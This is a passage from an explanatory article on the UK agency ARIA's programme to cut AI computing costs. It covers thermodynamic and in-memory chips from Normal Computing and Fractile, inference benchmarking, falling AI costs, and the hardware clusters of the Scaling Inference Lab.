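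Their analysis assumes that sampling takes no energy, but real electronics would use energy to read the voltages. At one picojoule per reading, reading 1,000 oscillators 20,000 times would use 20 microjoules. Bramhavar gave a range of 1 to 10 trillion operations per joule for digital chips on sale in 2023. At that efficiency, a digital chip could invert a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix for about 100 to 1,000 microjoules, so the readings alone would limit the saving to between 5-fold and 50-fold.

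### CN101 and the thousandfold goal

Some tasks, such as generating images with diffusion models like Stable Diffusion, need the samples themselves rather than their average. Normal designed its first chip, CN101, largely for these models. According to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), Normal completed the chip's tape-out, the release of the finished design to the manufacturer, in June 2025. In August, an engineer in Los Angeles ran the first test and got data from the chip.

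Unlike the circuit board, CN101 uses digital processing, which Normal's researchers told Quanta is easier to scale up and can handle more kinds of computation. A digital circuit uses energy whenever it switches, so any energy saving has to come from switching less than a GPU does for the same result, for example by replacing precise arithmetic with low-energy random steps. CN101 can't rely on a physical process to do the calculation without that switching. Signaloid proposed from the start to run ideas from analogue thermodynamic computing on digital hardware, and Normal's first chip has moved in the same direction.

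When Normal Computing announced the tape-out, it described CN101 as a step towards using up to 1,000 times less energy on selected AI and scientific workloads. That is a goal for a series of chips, and a successful first test does not show how close CN101 comes to it. On its product page, *Normal ASICs*, the company describes benchmarking as still to come, and Quanta reported that other experts had yet to assess the chip. A fair comparison with a GPU would run the same image model to the same quality on both and count all the energy used, including by any ordinary processor feeding CN101.

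CN101 handles problems with 256 variables. Its successor, CN201, is due in 2026 and will handle more than 1,000. Normal wants it to generate images of the kinds in ImageNet, a standard research collection. A third chip, due in 2029, is meant to generate small-scale video. An earlier roadmap, reported in Tom's Hardware's *World's first thermodynamic computing chip reaches tape-out*, scheduled that chip for 2028. Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who simulates thermodynamic computers, told Quanta that designs so far are only as capable as the small neural networks of around 1990.

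Samsung's Catalyst Fund led a $50 million round for Normal Computing that ARIA reported in March 2026, bringing the company's total funding to more than $85 million. The money does not all go to thermodynamic chips, because the company is also developing AI software that helps semiconductor firms design ordinary chips (Goldman, 2026, *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*).

### Fractile's change of emphasis

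Fractile has raised far more. Its ARIA project aims to show that analogue in-memory circuits can multiply matrices more densely and efficiently than anything else, and then use the results in the company's inference chips. ARIA said it was an open question whether the circuits would be precise enough for large-scale training, which the programme set out to make cheaper.

It is unclear whether the commercial chip will use those analogue circuits. Flaherty reported in *CEO interview* that Fractile was developing in-memory computing with SRAM. The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) likewise described a chip that multiplies matrices inside SRAM cells, which avoids most of the need for DRAM, the denser memory that computers usually keep on separate chips. Designers can do this multiplication with analogue currents or with small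 digital circuits next to the cells, and neither article specifies which Fractile chose.

By November 2026 Fractile was emphasising a different approach, custom DRAM stacked with logic in three dimensions (Stanciuc, 2026, *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*). Goodwin argues that processors have become about a million times faster over 25 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data, has grown only 40-fold. Stacking the memory shortens the distance data has to travel, but it helps digital arithmetic as much as analogue. Fractile's fundraising is therefore evidence of demand for faster memory, and much weaker evidence for the method ARIA paid to investigate.

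Fractile's advertised speed gains have also shrunk. The Next Web reported that the company first claimed 100 times the speed of GPU systems and later 25 times, both at a tenth of the cost. In November, Goodwin claimed up to 10 times the speed. These comparisons may use different baselines, and the results Fractile had published by May came only from simulations and small pieces of silicon. Even the claimed tenfold cost saving, which applies to inference, is a hundredth of what ARIA is aiming for.

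Fractile's first commercial chip is due in 2027. Dina's *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had made an initial agreement to buy about $250 million of chips. The November round brought in more public money, from the government's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) put the round at over £500 million, about 100 times ARIA's award. ARIA can't take much credit for discovering Fractile, which had raised $15 million from investors including the NATO Innovation Fund three months before ARIA announced its grant.

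Fractile's move towards memory has precedents. Semiconductor Engineering's *Is In-Memory Compute Still Alive?* reports that in-memory computing has not succeeded commercially and that some companies have switched from analogue to digital versions or given up. Gordon Cooper, a product manager at the chip-design company Synopsys, told the magazine that it is easy to put multipliers on a chip and much harder to keep them supplied with data.

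### Getting from inference to training

McMahon's project at Cornell is developing training methods and neural networks for low-precision hardware designed for inference. If new hardware reaches the market through inference, somebody still has to make it work for training.

Stochastic rounding is a known technique that can make imprecision tolerable. If a chip can change a parameter only in steps of 0.0078, it can handle adjustments of 0.0001 by taking a full step at random, about once in every 78 adjustments, instead of discarding them all. The updates average out to the right value even though each one is wrong, and a noisy device could supply the randomness.

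Rajendran's team at King's combines in-memory circuits with stochastic computing, which represents a number as the share of 1s in a random stream of bits. To multiply 0.5 by 0.4, a single logic gate compares two independent streams bit by bit and outputs a 1 only when both bits are 1, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The drawback is that averaging is slow, as it is in Normal's inverter, and getting the answer to within about 0.01 takes some 1,600 bits. The team also wants to avoid backpropagation by using learning methods in which circuits respond only when an event occurs.

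Scellier's team at Rain AI proposed to test equilibrium propagation, another alternative to backpropagation, before anyone commits to a chip. The team would use it to train simulated analogue networks as large as modern deep-learning models. Kendall's team, also at Rain AI, is working on hardware for second-order optimisation, which means training methods that use curvature. Its analogue arrays would multiply a vector by the inverse of a matrix without first writing out the whole inverse, so they could avoid reading and storing most of the numbers that a full matrix inverter produces.

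## From chips to whole systems: the Scaling Inference Lab and the 2026 merger

ARIA chose its 12 projects to make training cheaper. Four months after it announced them, Bramhavar was asking the teams whether their targets still made sense. OpenAI had released models that reason at length before answering, so developers could improve results by using more computation for inference instead of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published methods for training models much larger than the GPT-3 in ARIA's benchmark. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted that he had not predicted how the work would split between pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning (later adjustment) and repeated inference, which have different hardware requirements.

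He asked the teams whether to replace the cost target with a hardware specification such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, provided that it included all costs, because specifications miss too much of what makes a machine useful. They also wanted up-to-date figures for the machines they had to beat.

On 17 February 2025, ARIA opened a competition for a team to supply the workloads and commercial baselines, both of which it described as "moving targets". It offered up to £2 million, twice what it had offered evaluators the previous June. The winner would pick representative models, run them on commercial hardware and report costs every quarter from May 2025 to September 2027. The budget was too small to train a large language model, so the team would have to extrapolate from smaller tests.

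### Keeping score

The winner was probably a group from the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London, which released TEAS, a benchmark for AI inference, in September 2026. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) credits Scaling Compute with funding the benchmark but does not mention the contract. TEAS may instead have come out of the grant for the programme's university simulation project, which Edinburgh and Imperial share with Cambridge. Sykes reported that award as £4.5 million in *New collaboration to transform the performance and sustainability of AI models*.

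TEAS includes agentic tasks, in which a model uses outside software tools. An expensive accelerator can sit idle while a tool runs, so the researchers time the accelerator and the tool separately. They estimate the cost of renting and of buying the hardware, and cover chips from Tenstorrent and Cerebras as well as GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. The benchmark covers only inference, although the contract also asked for pre-training and fine-tuning. Direct energy measurements are still to come.

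The researchers found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. An earlier Edinburgh-led benchmark, *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off between software systems for running mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). One system was as accurate as another and needed hardware that cost nearly 60 per cent less, but it took 0.15 seconds per token instead of 0.058. The cheaper system would therefore suit overnight document processing better than a chatbot.

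Commercial hardware has meanwhile improved a great deal. In 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt. Forkast reported that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200, which is from the same generation as the H100s behind ARIA's original target. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself. Still, a startup that set out in 2024 to cut that generation's energy use twentyfold, and succeeded, would now only roughly match the GB300 on this test.

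ARIA's benchmarkers also have better-equipped rivals. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs an open-source benchmark continuously on more than 1,000 chips that together draw about 2 megawatts. At 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost £3.5 million a year, more than ARIA's entire benchmarking budget. TEAS is more likely to be useful for testing unusual chips that the larger benchmarks leave out.

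### A thousandfold fall without new hardware

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, this cost would fall a thousandfold in 2.7 years, slightly less than the roughly three years ARIA's teams have for their projects. Some costs have fallen faster, such as that of answering a question on a PhD-level science test, which fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

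Epoch's figure is the price of a result, whereas ARIA's target is the price of hardware that can do a fixed job. The price of a result can fall while the price of the hardware stays the same. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model the same size that uses them all. Developers can also lower the price of a result by training a small model to match an older large one, writing faster software or accepting lower profits.

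Ho and colleagues reported that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubles only every 2.7 years. Even the twentyfold gain between NVIDIA's generations, which includes better software, would leave another 50-fold improvement to come from elsewhere.

This is hard to reconcile with Bramhavar's founding claim that algorithmic advances rarely change the industry's fundamental dynamics. The claim was wrong about the price of a given capability, but it holds up better when applied to who can afford to work at the frontier, because developers spend what they save on more ambitious models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Few organisations could afford one, even if older models became much cheaper.

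In February 2025, Bramhavar wrote that algorithms research moves at "breakneck pace". He concluded that new hardware should either add to those gains or lead to new kinds of algorithm. A chip that cut costs tenfold would equal about 11 months of Epoch's trend, in addition to any gains from algorithms. But a specialised chip takes years to make, and by the time it is ready, AI developers may have less use for the operation it speeds up.

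### From component to rack

The programme's emphasis has since moved from training to inference. In September 2026, ARIA described the 2024 target as a cut in the cost of "running large-scale AI", although the original call was about training and is still worded that way in ARIA's archive of funding calls. There is a good case for the change, since inference accounts for most of AI's computing cost and energy use, according to CommonAI (2026), which runs ARIA's new test laboratory. But Bramhavar had chosen training partly because companies were already investing heavily in inference, and they have invested far more since.

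Inference also shows why a better chip may not make a better machine. A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed depends mainly on how fast the hardware multiplies matrices. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and its speed depends mainly on how fast memory delivers the parameters. DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion active parameters take up 37 gigabytes at one byte each. If memory delivers 3.7 terabytes a second, reading them takes ten milliseconds for each token, which limits a single user to 100 tokens a second. Multipliers a thousand times faster would shorten prefill but would not raise that limit.

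A component can also be more useful in a complete system than it seems on its own. If processors spend half their time waiting for data, a network that eliminates the wait doubles their output.

ARIA and CommonAI launched the Scaling Inference Lab in February 2026 to test such effects in rack-scale systems, which are complete cabinets of processors, memory, networking, power and cooling. CommonAI, which had started five months earlier to build shared AI infrastructure, runs the Lab through its non-profit arm. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* describes each rack as a "structured pilot" that combines one unproven technology with an otherwise working system. Users run real models on the rack, and the Lab compares the results with those of commercial machines. ARIA plans a new rack every six months. It pays for integration and testing, while the company behind the technology contributes matching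 money or technical work.

Adding one new technology at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a gain or a loss. The result still depends on which commercial machine the Lab picks for comparison and how well each side tunes its software. The partners have a commercial interest in the outcome, so outsiders will need to see the methods as well as the scores. CommonAI's chief executive, Gavin Ferris, has promised "open benchmarks".

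### The four clusters

The first cluster, with Quettaflop AI, tests whether cheap or older GPUs can run modern models through pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers among several processors. With 80 layers and eight GPUs, each GPU handles ten layers and passes its results to the next. If the results for one token are 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, an inexpensive 10-gigabit link can carry those 16 kilobytes in 13 microseconds. The GPUs therefore don't need the costly high-speed links of a modern rack. However, every token must still pass through all eight GPUs in turn, so the method is better at serving many users than at giving one user a fast answer.

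Older GPUs also use more electricity. Based on Artificial Analysis figures, serving one agent takes about 11 watts on the GB300 rack and 220 watts on an H200. At 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.2 pence an hour on the GB300 and 4.4 pence on the H200, so the older hardware has to be cheap enough to make up the difference.

Callosum's cluster combines different kinds of accelerator and gives each the work that suits it. One chip might handle prefill while another with faster memory handles decode. The first chip then has to send its intermediate results to the second, which takes 80 milliseconds per gigabyte over a 100-gigabit link. The software that assigns the work has to save more time than these transfers take.

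The third cluster uses optical switches from Oriole Networks. An ordinary network switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads where the data is going and converts it back. An optical circuit switch sets up a path in advance and lets the light straight through, but no data can flow while it changes paths. If the change takes ten milliseconds, a 400-gigabit link could have carried 500 megabytes in that time. If it takes ten nanoseconds, the figure is only 500 bytes. Oriole's cluster is meant to switch in nanoseconds. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026) says that Oriole and the chipmaker AMD will use the Lab to deploy the first large-scale AI system that moves data between chips with light.

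Lumai, an Oxford company, is the partner for the fourth cluster. Its Iris servers do arithmetic with light, representing numbers as brightness and multiplying matrices with lenses and other passive parts. In an announcement reprinted by Photonics Online as *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* (2026), Lumai claims a potential 90 per cent cut in data-centre power and a total cost around a tenth of that of GPU systems. It describes the optical calculation's energy use as negligible, but a complete system also needs a light source and, like a resistor grid, converters to and from digital numbers.

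Lumai intends Iris mainly for prefill, with silicon chips doing the decoding. It claims that this combination is at least 16 times more energy-efficient than silicon alone. If decode runs on the same silicon as before, its energy use doesn't change. Even if optical prefill used no energy, the total could then fall 16-fold only if decode originally accounted for no more than a sixteenth of it. That might be true of long documents with very short answers. If the two phases originally used equal amounts of energy, eliminating the energy used by prefill would only halve the total.

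David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's system the most mature optical computing platform the agency had evaluated. Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, said the collaboration "validates our roadmap", but the deployment had not yet happened. The Lab has not published measurements that would settle the matter for any of the four clusters, and ARIA's *All Insights* index listed no article with such results by 30 November 2026. In June, the government had said that the Lab was "already delivering results", but its example was Oriole's planned deployment. Kao Data (2026), a data-centre operator, announced only in October that CommonAI had chosen it to host the Lab.

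### What is left of the inspiration from nature

None of the four clusters is built around useful noise or a circuit that settles into its lowest-energy state. Lumai comes closest to the founding idea because it uses a physical process to do the calculation. Old GPUs connected in a pipeline have little to do with the efficiency of living cells, and mixed processors and optical switches are also mostly conventional engineering.

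The Lab's partner list includes none of the teams from the 2024 research portfolio. Normal Computing and Fractile, for example, are still developing their chips. The list does include an optical processor, although ARIA turned down many optical computing proposals for the main programme in 2024.

ARIA's rationale for the Lab is economic. In ARIA's account, Bramhavar argues that most of the industry pursues peak performance through closely integrated, proprietary systems built mostly from one kind of chip. He believes costs can fall much faster with low-power processors, new networks and software, and open interfaces. Startups currently have no open machine on which to demonstrate their technology. A rack that accepts parts from different suppliers could later hold a less conventional chip, and a cluster of older GPUs at least serves the original aim of relying less on leading-edge factories.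 The Lab therefore follows more clearly from Bramhavar's argument about cost and access than from his argument about nature.

The Lab accounts for all of the programme's budget growth. In February 2026, ARIA gave the budget as nearly £50 million. The later figure of nearly £100 million includes ARIA's £50 million commitment to the Lab, and the government has added more funding.

| Funding | Amount | Source |
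|---|---|---|
| Original research programme | nearly £50m | ARIA |
| Scaling Inference Lab | £50m, including an initial £16m grant to CommonAI | ARIA |
| Expansion of the Lab | at least £20m | UK government |

The government's contribution, announced in June 2026, brings the Lab's total funding to at least £70 million, more than ARIA set aside for inventing the new hardware. The same plan includes £150 million to buy new inference chips for a national supercomputer, so a company that does well in the Lab may soon find a public-sector customer. The Lab has also partnered with a separate £100 million procurement scheme run by the government's Sovereign AI fund.

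### The merger and the search for successors

On 3 August 2026, ARIA reorganised its work into seven opportunity spaces and made Nature Computes Better part of Nature-Inspired Computation. Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, explained that directors in different fields kept arriving at the same technologies and engineering problems. New directors, who had previously spent their first months defining their own spaces, as Bramhavar did, could also now start on a programme straight away. Every live programme and project, she wrote, "continues exactly as planned".

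The new space has a wider scope. *Nature-Inspired Computation* (Donoghue and Bramhavar, 2026) includes learning and perception alongside computing, and cites limited datasets as well as unsustainable energy use as reasons to find other ways of scaling AI. ARIA lists two programmes in the space. Scaling Compute keeps the thousandfold cost target, and Olfactory Perception aims to give machines a sense of smell.

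Bramhavar's term is also ending, and ARIA is dividing the leadership between two posts. A Scaling Inference Lab Director will run the Lab and work out its governance and long-term funding. A new Programme Director will develop further programmes in Nature-Inspired Computation. ARIA does not mention the existing research projects in its description of the Programme Director job, although Scaling Compute is due to run until autumn 2027. By late November 2026, applications for Programme Director had closed, the Lab post was still open, and ARIA had not announced an appointment to either.
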